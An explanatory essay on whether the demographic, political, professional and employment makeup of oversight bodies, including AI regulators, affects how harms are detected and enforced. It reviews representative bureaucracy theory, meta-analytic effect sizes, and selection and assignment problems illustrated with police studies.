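# Does the composition of oversight bodies change how AI risks get noticed and regulated?

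## What does it mean for the staff of an oversight body to matter?

An oversight body is any organisation or group that checks the developers or users of artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include regulators, inspectorates, testing institutes, expert panels, standards committees, auditors and the safety committee of a company's board. The composition of such a body is the mix of demographic, political, professional and employment backgrounds among its members or staff. People who want AI regulators to be more diverse, or to include fewer former employees of AI companies, assume that composition affects the work. Nearly all the evidence on that assumption comes from older agencies such as police forces, tax offices and schools, which governments have run for far longer than they have tried to oversee AI.

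Staff could make a difference at three stages. The first is detection, which means finding and recording an existing harm or violation. If only one of two testers probing a chatbot speaks Swahili, only that tester can learn that it answers dangerous questions in Swahili that it refuses in English. The second is priority-setting, which means choosing what to pursue. An agency with forty complaints may have enough people to investigate only six, and an official who once lost a job to faulty screening software might pick the complaint about a hiring tool over the one about leaked source code. The third is enforcement, which is whatever the agency does after detection, such as issuing an order, a fine or a ban, or dropping the case. Two officials may agree that a developer reported a serious incident late but disagree about whether to impose a fine or send a letter.

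An agency can only fine companies for harms that an inspector has recorded. Its fines may therefore look even-handed when inspectors have missed a whole class of harms.

"Background" covers at least four things. Demographic composition means sex, race, age, class origin and the like, while political composition means party and ideology. Professional composition means training, such as whether the staff are lawyers, engineers, economists or social workers. The fourth is former employers, which matter most where people move between a regulator and the industry it regulates, in either direction (the "revolving door"). Every official has a background of all four kinds, but findings about one kind do not carry over to another. For example, a study showing that female police officers handle assault complaints differently from male officers gives no reason to expect engineers to regulate more strictly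 than lawyers.

### Representative bureaucracy

The oldest theory on the subject, representative bureaucracy, holds that a public workforce that demographically resembles the population will serve that population's interests better. The name comes from the title of J. Donald Kingsley's 1944 book about class in the British civil service. David Bazelon wrote in a review for Partisan Review (1945) that competitive examinations replaced royal patronage in the nineteenth century, but tested an expensive classical education. Kingsley estimated that a middle-class boy in Britain had about 35 times a working-class boy's chance of going to university, a figure later cited by Subramaniam (1967) in *Representative Bureaucracy*.

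Kingsley went further and traced the Foreign Office's mistakes of the 1930s to the conservative class composition of its staff. Bazelon was dismissive, and the example is weak evidence because there is no comparable office with different staff from the same period. Kingsley also used "representative" in a sense that later writers mostly dropped. He held that every bureaucracy represents whichever class rules. According to Van Ryzin and Riccucci (2017), in *Representative Bureaucracy*, he wanted the civil service to keep up with a country that was becoming more middle-class.

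American writers turned this into an argument about democracy. According to Meier's *Representative Bureaucracy and Social Equity* (2022), the political scientist Norton Long argued in 1952 that elected institutions were too small to represent every interest in American society and that the civil service could make up some of the shortfall. Long also argued that officials' origins and experience shape their values, which in turn shape their decisions.

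The field still takes its vocabulary from about three pages of Frederick Mosher's *Democracy and the Public Service* (1968). Mosher defined passive representation as the degree to which officials collectively "mirror the total society" in their origins. Active representation occurs when an official will "press for the interests and desires" of the people he supposedly represents, which in current usage usually means making decisions that favour people who share the official's background. Mosher wrote that too little was known about how a person's background affects conduct in office to assume that passive representation produces active representation. He also worried that active representation "run rampant" would threaten orderly democratic government, because special interests do not add up to the general interest.

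For some years researchers mainly measured the makeup of the civil service. Subramaniam compared the social origins of civil servants in several countries. Kenneth Meier, who became the central figure in the field, reused Kingsley's title for *Representative Bureaucracy* (1975). In it, he adapted the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality, to compare the occupational backgrounds of US federal employees with those of the public. The workforce as a whole resembled the country fairly well, but the senior grades, where officials run bureaus and divisions, resembled it much less. Meier also cautioned that a representative bureaucracy is not necessarily responsive.

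Scholars still disagreed about whether officials acted on behalf of the groups they came from. David Rosenbloom doubted that hiring more minority officials would have more than a marginal effect on this "active representation", while Kranz expected such officials to reflect their group's wishes even without meaning to. Thompson (1976) reviewed the literature in *Minority Groups in Public Bureaucracies* and concluded that nonwhite officials in the United States did act for their racial groups under certain circumstances, but he warned that many of the studies had serious flaws.

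In the empirical studies that followed, researchers usually measure the share of an agency's staff who belong to some group, or whether an individual official and client belong to the same group, and test whether clients from that group do better. Selden (1997) studied district offices of the Farmers Home Administration, a US federal lending agency. For African Americans, Hispanics and Asian Americans, the group's share of the programme's resources varied significantly with its share of the staff.

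Studies of this type commonly treat such a correlation as active representation. Meier's 2022 paper explains why this inference can fail in both directions. The clients might have received the money anyway. Or an official may try hard to help but fail because the agency forbids it or the client declines the offer. Active representation then took place but does not appear in the data.

Staff can also affect results without doing anything, through symbolic representation, which is a change in how the public responds to an agency because of who works there. Mosher hinted at this when he called a passively representative workforce a symbol with value of its own, and Van Ryzin and Riccucci describe it as the newest branch of the theory. People who see officials like themselves may trust the agency more and cooperate with it. In *Theoretical Frontiers in Representative Bureaucracy*, Meier (2019)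 gives the example of sexual assault. Police forces with more women are associated with a greater willingness to report the crime and with more arrests for it. An oversight body that relies on complaints and whistleblowers could detect more harm in the same way, without extra effort from its inspectors. Meier's later paper adds, from qualitative research, that the symbolic benefit is smaller where an agency has a history of treating a group badly.

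Staff can influence how their colleagues behave, as well as how clients do. Meier cites a study by Li in which white highway patrol officers who worked with Latino officers did less racial profiling of Latino drivers, though Li found no such pattern for white officers who worked with African Americans. This effect, which Meier calls contagion, makes it harder to measure the effect of staff by comparing one officer with another, because working together may already have changed the officer used for comparison.

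### Conditions for active representation

Nobody in the field expects passive representation to turn into active representation everywhere. Two conditions appear in almost every statement of the theory. The official must have discretion, meaning room to choose what to examine, how to classify it or what sanction to seek. And the identity in question must be salient, which is to say that it matters to the official and bears on the decision at hand. Meier (2019) writes the dependence as an equation:

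AR = β₁PR + β₂C + β₃(C × PR) + ε

Here AR is active representation, which researchers usually measure by the benefits a group receives. PR is passive representation, C is a feature of the setting such as discretion, and ε stands for everything else. One more unit of passive representation changes AR by β₁ + β₃C, so the effect of staff composition depends on the setting. If both discretion and salience (the relevance of staff identity to the question) are necessary, C has to combine them, and the effect should fall to zero when either is missing. An average over many agencies therefore mixes large effects with small ones, and even a large average need not apply to an AI regulator whose staff have a different amount of discretion.

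The third condition is that officials must keep the values they bring to the job. Meier regards this as the main barrier once discretion and salience are in place. Agencies train recruits in the agency's values, then promote those who act on them and punish those who do not, so an official who acts for an outside group takes a personal risk. The risk is lower at some agencies, such as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whose mission of fighting discrimination at work means representing the disadvantaged. The No Child Left Behind law had a similar effect on American schools. It required each school to meet performance standards for every subgroup of pupils as well as overall, so a teacher who raised minority pupils' scores was also helping the school.

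Webeck and Lee (2022), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Representative Bureaucracy*, examine the reasoning that demographic characteristics shape upbringing, upbringing shapes values, and values shape decisions. They find each link less certain than the literature assumes. Two Black officials may have grown up with quite different messages about race, depending on class, sex and family, and one who heard mostly negative messages may be reluctant to push for racial equity. There is little direct research on the link from values to decisions. Webeck and Lee note that in Selden's work on rural housing loans, whether officials saw serving minority interests as part of their role mattered more than their race, which was at best a rough proxy for that view.

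### Rules and discretion

A different tradition would predict that composition hardly matters. The German sociologist Max Weber described a bureaucracy in which written rules define each office, a hierarchy supervises it, and trained professionals decide cases without regard to who is involved. In the perfect version, nothing personal enters official business, so replacing one official with another doesn't change the decision. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) stresses that Weber meant this as an ideal type, a simplified model for analysis, and that it is a misreading to treat it as a description of traditional agencies. The model still predicts that who holds a post matters less as the rules become more precise and the training more thorough.

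The prediction is about right for some programmes. Meier's example is the US Social Security retirement system, which applies precise standards to everyone. Its racial bias came from the statute, which at first excluded domestic and farm workers, so different clerks would not have helped them. But Social Security's disability programmes gave local officials more say, and discrimination followed. The socialisation half of the argument also has support. *Unrepresentative Bureaucracy*, an article in the journal *Sociology*, criticised the study of civil servants' origins for assuming that life before the job is vital to their later attitudes.

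The best-known reply on rules is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the political scientist Lipsky (1980). Lipsky argued that the everyday decisions of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public add up to the policy an agency actually carries out. More rules do not necessarily reduce these workers' discretion. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could enforce them only selectively, and police officers could not make an arrest for every infraction they saw. Prison guards filed reports on inmates for "silent insolence", an offence that depended on what a guard took to be a dirty look. Federal civil-rights compliance officers, the case nearest to AI oversight, had so many duties and so few resources that they were free to set their own priorities.

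Lipsky's argument restores the possibility that staff matter, but it does not show that their backgrounds do. He explains front-line workers' behavior by the structure of their work. People who arrive with different ideals face the same caseload and adopt similar shortcuts to get through it. A Black welfare officer and a white one, or a former engineer and a former lawyer, could therefore be using their discretion in much the same way by the end of their second year.

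A separate objection is that composition matters but has bad effects. Hong-Hai Lim, in a 2006 article, treated active representation as partiality, in which officials bend the rules for people like themselves. Meier answers that critics compare Weber's ideal bureaucracy with the worst real cases, when they should compare existing agencies that are representative with those that are not. Officials may also get better results for people like themselves because they understand them better or speak their language. This defence is reasonable, but most of the studies Meier relies on use agency-wide totals, which cannot reveal officials' motives.

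Meier proposes a test for whether a teacher wants equity or simply favours Black pupils. Suppose Black pupils make up 20 per cent of a school and 10 per cent of its gifted classes. A teacher who wants equity will do less to raise the second figure as it approaches 20 per cent, while a teacher who favours Black pupils will keep trying to raise it. Meier thinks Hong's study of English and Welsh police fits the equity pattern, because changes in racial composition had more effect in forces whose earlier tactics had been the most unequal.

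### Four different claims

"Diversity matters in regulators" can mean four things, and evidence for one of them often does duty for the rest.

One claim is that staff with different backgrounds hold different views, which interviews and surveys can establish. Aberbach and Rockman (1976) used 1970 interviews with 126 political appointees and senior career officials in US domestic agencies. They found that views on the government's role in social services, and on who lacked political representation, differed especially by party and by agency. This finding concerns political composition, and it does not show whether agencies attracted like-minded people or made them so. On professional composition, Konisky cautions that officials may disagree with the public because their specialised experience has taught them things the public does not know, and that they may still serve the public well.

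Showing that staff act differently takes more than showing that they hold different attitudes. Webeck and Lee point to a study by Bradbury and Kellough, which found that Black administrators shared Black citizens' attitudes towards local policy but did not check whether the administrators acted on them. To check, a researcher needs records of individual decisions and some assurance that the officials being compared handled similar cases, which is hard to establish.

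Another claim is that the agency's outputs, such as its loans, inspections, fines or published findings, differ with its staff. Differences between individual officials may not show up in these outputs if a supervisor overrules them or if one official's leniency offsets another's severity. Outputs can also change without any official giving any case special treatment. Meier cites research on schools where a more representative teaching staff was associated with a shift from expulsions and out-of-school suspensions towards milder discipline. A policy change alone could explain that shift.

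Most people care about whether outcomes for the public improve, but even solid evidence of improvement may show little about how staff behaved. Xu and Meier found that girls in China did better in mathematics with female teachers than with male ones. Yet all the teachers and administrators they interviewed rejected favouring pupils by gender, and teachers of both sexes said they treated everyone alike. Further analysis suggested that girls responded better than boys to equal treatment, so outcomes had apparently improved without active representation. Staff conduct can just as easily change without improving outcomes. A testing institute might hire speakers of a dozen more languages and publish twice as many reports of dangerous chatbot answers, but users would be no safer if the developers fixed none of the reported problems.

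## How large is the average effect in studies of representative public agencies?

The main meta-analysis of representative bureaucracy, *How Bureaucratic Representation Affects Public Organizational Performance* (Ding, Lu and Riccucci, 2021), statistically pools 648 estimates from 80 studies, 69 of them observational and 11 experimental. Each estimate relates the makeup of an agency's staff to some measure of how well the agency performed, and the average is positive and very small.

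### How the average is calculated

The underlying studies measured different things, such as exam scores, arrests and survey answers. To combine results like these, a meta-analyst converts each one to a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship. Many studies report a regression and no correlation. In that case the analyst can recover r from the t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom, df, which roughly equal the number of cases. Wang (2024), in *Does symbolic representation matter?*, a later meta-analysis, uses the standard formula:

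r = √(t² / (t² + df))

A regression with t = 2 and 1,000 degrees of freedom gives r = 0.063. The analyst then applies Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

because the sampling variance of z is about 1/(n − 3), where n is the number of cases, whatever the true correlation is. Large studies have small variances and so get more weight. For correlations near zero the transformation hardly changes the number, and z and r are interchangeable for the purposes of this section.

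Ding and colleagues estimated a mean z of 0.029, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.031. That interval covers only uncertainty about the average, and the range of effects across agencies is far wider.

I², the share of the variation among estimates that sampling error cannot account for, was 93.7 per cent. Analysts usually calculate it as (Q − df)/Q, where Q is the sum of the squared distances between the estimates and their mean, with more weight on the precise estimates, and df is the number of estimates minus one. If all 648 estimates reflected one true effect, Q should be near 647. An I² of 93.7 per cent corresponds to a Q about sixteen times as large, so the effects do differ from study to study. But I² is a proportion and doesn't measure how far apart the effects are. When samples are very large, sampling error is tiny and even trivial differences produce a high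 I².

### What a correlation of 0.029 amounts to

A correlation of 0.029 means that staff composition accounts for 0.00084 of the variance in the outcome (r squared), or less than a tenth of one per cent. But squaring makes small effects look smaller than they are. If half of all clients succeed, and half deal with the more representative staff, the same correlation means success rates of about 51.5 per cent for that group and 48.5 per cent for the other. For every 1,000 clients in each group, about 29 more succeed with the more representative staff.

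The same correlation can matter more for rare outcomes. If inspectors find a serious violation on 5 per cent of their visits, a correlation of 0.029 would mean that one half of the inspectors find one on about 5.6 per cent of visits and the other half on about 4.4 per cent. The first half would then find over a quarter more violations. These inspection figures are hypothetical, and most of the pooled correlations come from regressions that hold other variables constant, so both translations are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

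A correlation as small as 0.029 is also very hard to detect from inside an agency, because it takes about 4,600 cases to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. An AI regulator that closed 200 cases a year would need about 23 years to accumulate that many.

Across studies, Ding and colleagues also found larger effects for race and gender than for other traits, and larger effects for front-line staff than for everyone else. They found no clear difference between active and symbolic representation, but this result is hard to interpret because most studies cannot separate the two.

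### Problems with the estimate

Of the 648 estimates, 449 were positive and three were negative, which leaves 196 at zero. It is strange that so few were negative, because if the true effect were 0.029 everywhere, about 18 per cent of studies with 1,000 cases each would come out negative by chance.

Part of the explanation is that Ding and colleagues entered some non-significant results as zero. Meta-analysts often do this when a paper reports only that a result was "not significant". It lowers the mean if the missing result was positive and raises it if the result was negative. If the true average is positive, more of the missing results should be positive than negative, so the practice would lower the mean overall. It also makes the studies' results look more alike than they were.

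Publication bias is the more serious worry because it nearly always inflates a mean. Ding and colleagues used two standard tests, Egger's and Begg's, to check whether small, imprecise studies tended to report different effects from large ones. They found evidence of publication bias in both tests but little sign of it in their regression analysis. Small studies can also report larger effects for other reasons, such as using a different research design. But the mean is only 0.029, so a small amount of inflation could account for the whole effect.

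Meier, who favours representative bureaucracy, thinks publication bias is plausible here. Authors are less likely to submit null results. The theory is also quite precise about when effects should appear, so researchers have mostly studied the places where they expected to find them. And it allows for interactions with hierarchy, critical mass, political representation and other factors, so researchers have more relationships to test.

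Meier compares this literature with a study he wrote with An and Song on mathematics teaching in 44 countries, which reported the result for every country. Girls scored significantly higher with a female teacher in five countries and significantly lower in six. The other 33 showed no significant difference. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in each direction. The six negative countries were Bahrain, Jordan, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Meier suggests that assigning women to teach girls there may be part of a system that keeps women subordinate. The 33 null results are compatible with a small benefit, since even several thousand pupils per country may be too few to detect a correlation of 0.029. The six negative results are harder to reconcile with the pooled data, because the entire meta-analysis contains only half as many.

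Double counting is also a problem, because the 80 studies supplied an average of eight estimates each, often from the same data with slightly different controls. Treating these estimates as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow and gives papers with many estimates too much weight in the mean. Wang instead used a three-level model, which separates variation within a sample from variation between samples, and found a mean of 0.062 with an interval from 0.031 to 0.093. By a rough calculation, treating all of Wang's estimates as independent would have given an interval of about 0.050 to 0.074. Averaging the estimates within each sample first gave a mean of 0.060, so the overlap in Wang's data greatly affected the precision but barely changed the mean. Ding, Lu and Riccucci report an interval about fifteen times narrower than Wang's, which is more than their larger number of studies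 can explain.

### Symbolic representation

Wang pooled 286 estimates from 28 studies, all of symbolic representation. The estimates ranged from −0.329 to 0.433, with 172 positive, 98 negative and 16 at zero, which is a much more believable mix of signs. Their mean of 0.062 is about twice the figure for representation in general. In the example of two equal groups, this mean corresponds to success rates of about 53 and 47 per cent.

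Wang also reported the variance of the true effects, 0.0069 between samples and 0.0031 within them. Together these give a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than the mean. If the effects follow a bell curve, the effect in a new, similar setting could easily lie anywhere from −0.14 to 0.26, and more representative staff would make the public's response worse in roughly a quarter of settings. An agency head who knows only the average therefore can't be confident even about the direction of the effect there.

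The pooled effect was larger for front-line staff (0.066) than for managers (0.030), and the interval for managers included zero. The gap was larger, and statistically significant, once Wang allowed for other differences between the studies. Ding, Lu and Riccucci also found larger effects at the front line, so this is one of the better-supported findings in the area. If this carried over to AI, who tests the models and answers the complaints line would matter more than who chairs the board. The two meta-analyses disagree about whether race and gender have larger effects than other identities. Wang found that they did not, but had only three samples on other identities.

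Representative staff will bring an oversight body more complaints only if people act differently, and the evidence on actions is thinner than the evidence on opinions. Wang found a pooled effect of 0.082 on attitudes and perceptions, and of 0.054 on behaviour, where the interval ran from −0.051 to 0.160. The difference between the two effects was not significant. In one experiment, women were more willing to recycle when women were better represented in the programme, but researchers found no such effect in later experiments on emergency preparedness and on helping prisoners return to society. Wang suggests that demanding requests may cancel the benefit; reporting one's own employer to a regulator is much more demanding than recycling.

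Experiments found larger effects than observational studies (0.082 against 0.049), although the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Wang takes this as further proof that symbolic representation is real, because random assignment rules out most confounding. However, most of the experiments are surveys in which people read about an imaginary agency. Meier points out that researchers sometimes have to describe a level of representation beyond anything in the real data for respondents to notice it. The experiments may therefore overstate the effect of a normal change in recruitment.

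Wang concluded that publication bias was not a major threat, which seems a little generous. The Egger test was fairly close to significance (p = 0.094), and there were only three unpublished studies, all dissertations, to compare with the published ones.

### Later syntheses

A workforce is representative if it resembles the public and diverse if it is mixed, so an agency in a town where nearly everyone is Black could be highly representative and not at all diverse. Ding and Riccucci (2023) pooled 253 estimates from 37 studies of workforce diversity and public performance, and found that the effect depended on context. Ding's dissertation, *How Can Bureaucratic Representation and Diversity Contribute to Public Service?* (2023), describes the effects of diversity as mixed, because diversity can make a workforce more inclusive while also increasing conflict between groups. In the dissertation's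 survey experiment on domestic violence, a staff shortage weakened the positive effect of women's representation on people's willingness to cooperate.

The most recent synthesis is about women in political office, so it bears only indirectly on agency staff. *Can Female Representation Reduce Corruption?* (2026) pooled 588 estimates from 57 studies and found less corruption where more women held office. The association was stronger when researchers measured perceptions of corruption instead of objective indicators, and when they left out country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. Both patterns suggest that some of the average comes from reputation and from lasting differences between countries.

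Pooling dozens of studies does not remove a confounder they share. Peveri and Tricaud (2026), in *Do Female Leaders Reduce Corruption?*, used a stronger design and got a null result. They examined close mayoral races between a man and a woman in Brazil over two decades, where the winner's sex is nearly random. Electing a woman had no detectable effect on corruption scores predicted from budgets, irregularities found in audits or legal sanctions. The one exception was a small group of towns that auditors picked at random during the earlier mayoral terms of that period. In those towns, male and female winners also differed sharply in how often they were incumbents, and incumbency affects corruption directly.

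### Is active representation unfair to others?

If active representation means bending the rules, as Lim objected, it may harm other people. The averages above don't show whether it does, because studies usually measure only whether the represented group gained.

Meier replies that researchers have rarely found that any group loses out. He cites studies of fire services, schools, job centres and child support offices in which minority clients did better and majority clients did no worse, and sometimes also gained. McCrea found that both men and women survived heart attacks more often when a female emergency physician treated them. Meier argues that this happens because many public benefits are not a fixed sum. When an official collects child support legally owed to one mother, no other mother loses anything. In his view, critics should have to show that the majority has fallen behind and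 that the cause was favouritism rather than, say, better communication.

This is a reasonable answer for child support, but the failure to find losses among other clients is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a minority makes up 20 per cent of an agency's clients, and its success rate rises by three percentage points entirely at the expense of everyone else. The success rate of the other 80 per cent then falls by only three quarters of a point, which a study big enough to detect the gain could easily miss. The argument that one group's gain need not be another's loss also suits regulators less well than schools, because an agency with forty complaints and the staff to investigate six can move one complaint up the list only by moving another down.

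Public opinion is a separate matter, and the evidence on it is mixed. Meier reviews two online experiments by Van Ryzin. In the first, a teacher gives a pupil extra help and a second attempt at a maths exam. Men thought this less fair when a female teacher did it for a girl, but had no such objection when a male teacher did it for a boy. In the second, a police officer lets a driver off for a minor traffic offence, and respondents, especially those from minorities, thought leniency towards white drivers unfair. Meier attributes the first result more to sexism among the men than to a problem with representation. He may be right, but an agency that depends on public cooperation has to deal with the reaction either way. In the recycling experiment, men became less willing to take part as the share of women rose. Andrews and colleagues found that residents of English local authorities had worse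 opinions of the more representative ones, even after controlling for the authorities' performance.

Baniamin and Jamil asked people in Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka about an imaginary committee on violence against women. Support was highest when exactly half of the officials were women, which suggests that people may object to imbalance more than to representation.

### How few of the studies concern regulators of firms

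Almost none of this research is about agencies that regulate companies. Bishu and Kennedy (2020), in *Trends and Gaps*, reviewed 96 journal articles on representative bureaucracy. Most concerned education or law enforcement, most were about the United States, and most dealt with race or sex. Meier lists nine policy areas that researchers have covered. Only the handling of discrimination complaints by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which can act against employers, clearly involves policing companies. The studies Wang describes involve police officers, teachers, employment counsellors, veterans' services and the like, and none involves an agency that inspects or licenses companies.

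Neither meta-analysis has a separate average for regulators. In the dissertation version of the 2021 paper, Ding compares studies by demographic trait, type of representation, rank of staff and the level at which researchers measured performance. Wang sorts policy areas only by whether the shared identity is salient in them. The means of 0.029 and 0.062 also come overwhelmingly from studies of demographic composition. Wang's few studies of other identities include military veterans and residents of Brazilian favelas. These studies offer no basis for predicting what happens when a regulator hires more conservatives, more engineers or more former employees of the firms it oversees.

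Some of this gap comes from where reviewers looked. Wang limited the main database search to public administration and used terms such as "symbolic representation". An economist's paper on factory inspectors would probably contain none of those terms. According to *Expanding the Boundaries of Representative Bureaucracy* (2025), the field has worked in an "academic silo" and made too little use of research on representation in health, social work and environmental policy.

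Even if more such papers turned up, they would not fit easily into the same average. A typical study in this literature tests whether an official shares a trait with a client, or a workforce with the people it serves. An inspector can't share a race or sex with a company. The people who might benefit from a different inspector are the company's workers, neighbours or users, whom the inspector may never meet.

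## How can an effect of staff be separated from selection and assignment?

Suppose an AI regulator's engineers open twice as many investigations as its lawyers. Engineers may approach the work differently, but the regulator may also have hired unusually zealous engineers, or sent them to the companies with the worst records. Selection is the process by which people with certain traits apply to an agency, get jobs there and stay. Assignment is the process by which particular staff receive particular cases, sites or shifts. Selection, assignment and incomplete records can each create a gap between two groups of staff or hide one. Some of the most careful attempts to deal with these problems concern US police forces, a few of which have released records of who worked where each day.

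### Selection into the agency

The Black officers in a police force are not a random sample of Black people. Ba, Kaplan and colleagues (2022), in *Who are the Police?*, suggest that forces may pick unusually conservative members of minority communities, who support existing police practice more than liberals do. In that case, Black and white officers would differ less than Black and white people in general. The Black officers' behaviour would also be a poor guide to how the rejected applicants would have behaved.

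Wirsching (2024), in *Barriers to Representation*, followed the careers of more than 58,000 New York City police officers to see where selection happens. People who passed the first entry exam roughly matched the city's population in party and race. After that, Republicans and white candidates were more likely to be hired, to be promoted and to stay past retirement age. Wirsching estimates that hiring Democratic applicants at the same rate as Republicans would have raised the number of Democratic recruits by up to 57 per cent. It is not clear from the data why the rates differed, but anyone who compares senior Democrats with senior Republicans in such a force is comparing people who were selected differently.

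The job can also change the people who do it. *Police Work and Political Identity* (Goncalves and Tuttle, 2024) compares people in Florida who passed the police entry exam with people who failed it in the same year. Passing raised the share registered as Republicans by 1.6 percentage points. It raised the chance of ever becoming a police officer by only 30 percentage points, because some who failed passed later and some who passed never joined. Dividing 1.6 by 0.30 gives the effect of actually working as an officer, which the paper estimates at 5.4 points using unrounded figures. Officers in the sample were 13.7 points more Republican than registered voters in general, so the job accounts for about 40 per cent of the gap and selection for the rest. The effect was larger in forces that already had more Republicans, and the paper found no effect among firefighters.

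An officer's party is partly a result of police work. If Republican officers make more arrests, their politics may be the cause, or years of making arrests may have changed their politics.

### Assignment to different cases

The way inspectors are assigned to sites can make comparisons between them badly misleading. In this invented example, two groups visit the same kinds of site, and the table gives the violations each group finds per 100 inspections.

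| | Risky sites | Safe sites | Share of inspections at risky sites | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 2 | 80% | 6.8 |
| Group B | 10 | 4 | 20% | 5.2 |

Group A's average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, and group B's is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. Group A finds two fewer violations than group B at both kinds of site, but its higher average makes it look stricter. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The gap of 1.6 is the sum of −2 from the difference between the inspectors and +3.6 from the difference between their workloads. Group A does 60 percentage points more of its inspections at risky sites, where group B finds six more violations than at safe ones, and 0.6 × 6 = 3.6.

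The solution is to compare the groups at the same kind of site, but this works only if the categories are narrow enough. If group A is assigned the worst of the risky sites, a comparison across risky sites will still mix the effect of staff with the effect of assignment. If group A never visits a safe site, no statistical adjustment can show what it would have found there.

Real workloads can be just as uneven. Ba, Knox and colleagues (2021) found in *The role of officer race and gender in police-civilian interactions in Chicago* that Black officers worked in districts with 47 per cent more violent crime per head. Comparing officers within a district does not solve the problem. In Wentworth, on the South Side, white officers worked almost entirely between 4 p.m. and midnight, while Black officers were more likely to work in the middle of the day.

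### Missing denominators

Police records usually list the people officers stopped or arrested but not those they saw and let pass, so researchers can't calculate what share of the people they saw officers stopped or arrested. Records that omit shifts without arrests create a similar problem. If one officer makes two arrests on each of 10 shifts and none on the next 90, and a colleague makes one arrest on each of 30 shifts and none on the next 70, the colleague makes more arrests, 30 against 20. But a researcher who has only the arrest records will calculate two arrests per shift for the first officer and one for the colleague.

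Ba and colleagues found that Black officers in Chicago made about two fewer arrests per 100 shifts than white officers in the same circumstances. When the researchers left out shifts without any enforcement, the estimate reversed, with Black officers making more arrests, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

A study by the sociologist Samuel Donahue has a related weakness. According to the American Sociological Association's *White Police Membership in Republican Party Associated with Racial Bias, Study Finds* (2023), he examined more than five million traffic stops by the Florida Highway Patrol and found a larger racial disparity in whom white Republican officers searched than in whom white Democratic officers searched. But the data cover only drivers whom officers chose to stop. An officer who stops Black drivers on flimsy grounds will stop many who give no reason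 for a search, which lowers that officer's search rate for Black drivers and can hide bias.

Donahue tried a test that avoids this problem. He compared the race of drivers stopped before sunset with that of drivers stopped after it, when officers have more trouble seeing who is driving. He found no detectable difference between Democratic and Republican officers in how often they stopped Black drivers, but such tests have little power to detect one. He calls his findings mainly descriptive.

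The same gap would appear in AI oversight if a testing team kept only the dangerous answers it got from a chatbot and discarded the record of prompts that produced none. Nobody could then tell whether one tester was better than another or had just tried more prompts.

### Traits that come in a bundle

Officers of different races may also differ in dialect, education, experience, politics and the neighbourhood they come from, and any of these could affect how they police. Ba, Ge and colleagues, in *Political diversity in U.S. police agencies*, estimate that 84 per cent of the Black officers they studied in Chicago were Democrats, against 53 per cent of the white officers. In Houston the figures were 66 and 18 per cent. A simple comparison of Democratic and Republican officers is therefore partly a comparison of Black and white officers, especially in Houston.

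How much this matters depends on the decision. A commander choosing whom to send on patrol needs the combined effect of all an officer's traits, because those traits can't be assigned separately. The combined effect is less useful for recruitment. If the effect came from growing up in the neighbourhood, a force could get the same result by recruiting local people of any race.

Researchers can sometimes separate one trait from the others that accompany it. In the 2021 study, Hispanic officers who spoke Spanish and those who did not made different numbers of arrests, but the difference disappeared once Ba and colleagues adjusted for length of service. The gap between Black and white officers hardly changed after the same adjustment, so inexperience does not explain it. Education, upbringing and other traits missing from the records still could.

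### Agencies that change several things at once

Comparing whole agencies adds another difficulty, because agencies seldom change only their staff. A police chief who wants to take sexual assault more seriously might recruit more women and set up a specialist unit in the same year. Reports of assault could then rise because of the unit. This is one reason to be cautious about the association Meier cites between the share of women in a force and the number of assaults people report.

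It can be just as unsafe to infer that minority staff made an outcome worse. Wilkins and Williams found more racial profiling in divisions of a police agency that had more Black officers. Black officers may adopt the habits of the force, but the agency may also have sent them to the neighbourhoods where profiling was already worst.

Even when a court imposes a change in staff, other changes can come with it. In the early 1970s about 10 per cent of new police officers in Chicago were Black. After lawsuits by the Afro-American Patrolmen's League and the US Department of Justice, hiring quotas took effect in 1974, and by 1975 the share was 40 per cent. The League's lawsuit also concerned promotion, assignment and discipline. A researcher who found that policing improved after 1974 would have to ask whether the cause was the new recruits or a change in how managers treated misconduct.

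### The Chicago police study

The 2021 study by Ba and colleagues handles assignment and missing denominators better than most. They spent three years on public-records requests and appeals to obtain data on 2.9 million shifts worked by nearly 7,000 officers from 2012 to 2015. Those officers made or took part in 1.6 million stops, arrests and uses of force. The data include shifts on which an officer took no action, so each officer's rates can be calculated per shift worked.

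The design relies on the way Chicago schedules its police. Officers request their usual working hours in advance, and seniority counts heavily in who gets which hours. Each officer also belongs to a "day-off group", whose rest days follow a calendar that the department issues late in the previous year, so officers cannot easily arrange to be away on the day when trouble breaks out. Officers normally work six days and then have two off. Because this eight-day cycle is longer than a week, most officers who work the first Tuesday in January will have some other Tuesday off that month, and a different officer takes the beat.

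Ba and colleagues compared officers only within the same month of the same year, day of the week, shift and beat (a patrol task, typically covering less than a square mile). One such cell might be every Tuesday evening in January 2012 on beat 251, or about four shifts. They then estimated

Y_ij = α_i + Σ_r β_r · 1(R_ij = r) + ε_ij

Here Y_ij is the number of stops, arrests or uses of force on shift j in cell i. The term α_i accounts for whatever the shifts in that cell have in common, such as a high crime rate. R_ij is the officer's demographic group, 1(R_ij = r) equals one if the officer belongs to group r and zero otherwise, and ε_ij is everything else. The difference between β for Black officers and β for white officers is the average gap between the two groups in comparable circumstances.

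This comparison is fair only if supervisors do not pick officers by race for particular conditions within a cell. The estimate would be wrong if they assigned white officers to the one Tuesday with a protest, or ordered Black officers to stay in their cars. An officer's own choice to patrol a quieter corner of the beat does not bias the estimate, because that choice is part of the behaviour under study. In the later article on politics, Ba and colleagues checked crime records and found no statistically detectable difference in the conditions that different groups of officers faced within cells.

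Per 100 shifts, Black officers made 15.16 fewer stops than white officers (29 per cent of the citywide average for white officers), made 1.93 fewer arrests (21 per cent) and used force 0.10 fewer times (32 per cent). Most of the difference involved Black civilians. Black officers stopped them 12.55 fewer times, or 39 per cent of white officers' average for that group, and stopped white civilians 1.31 fewer times, or 17 per cent. Force against Black civilians accounted for 83 per cent of the gap in uses of force.

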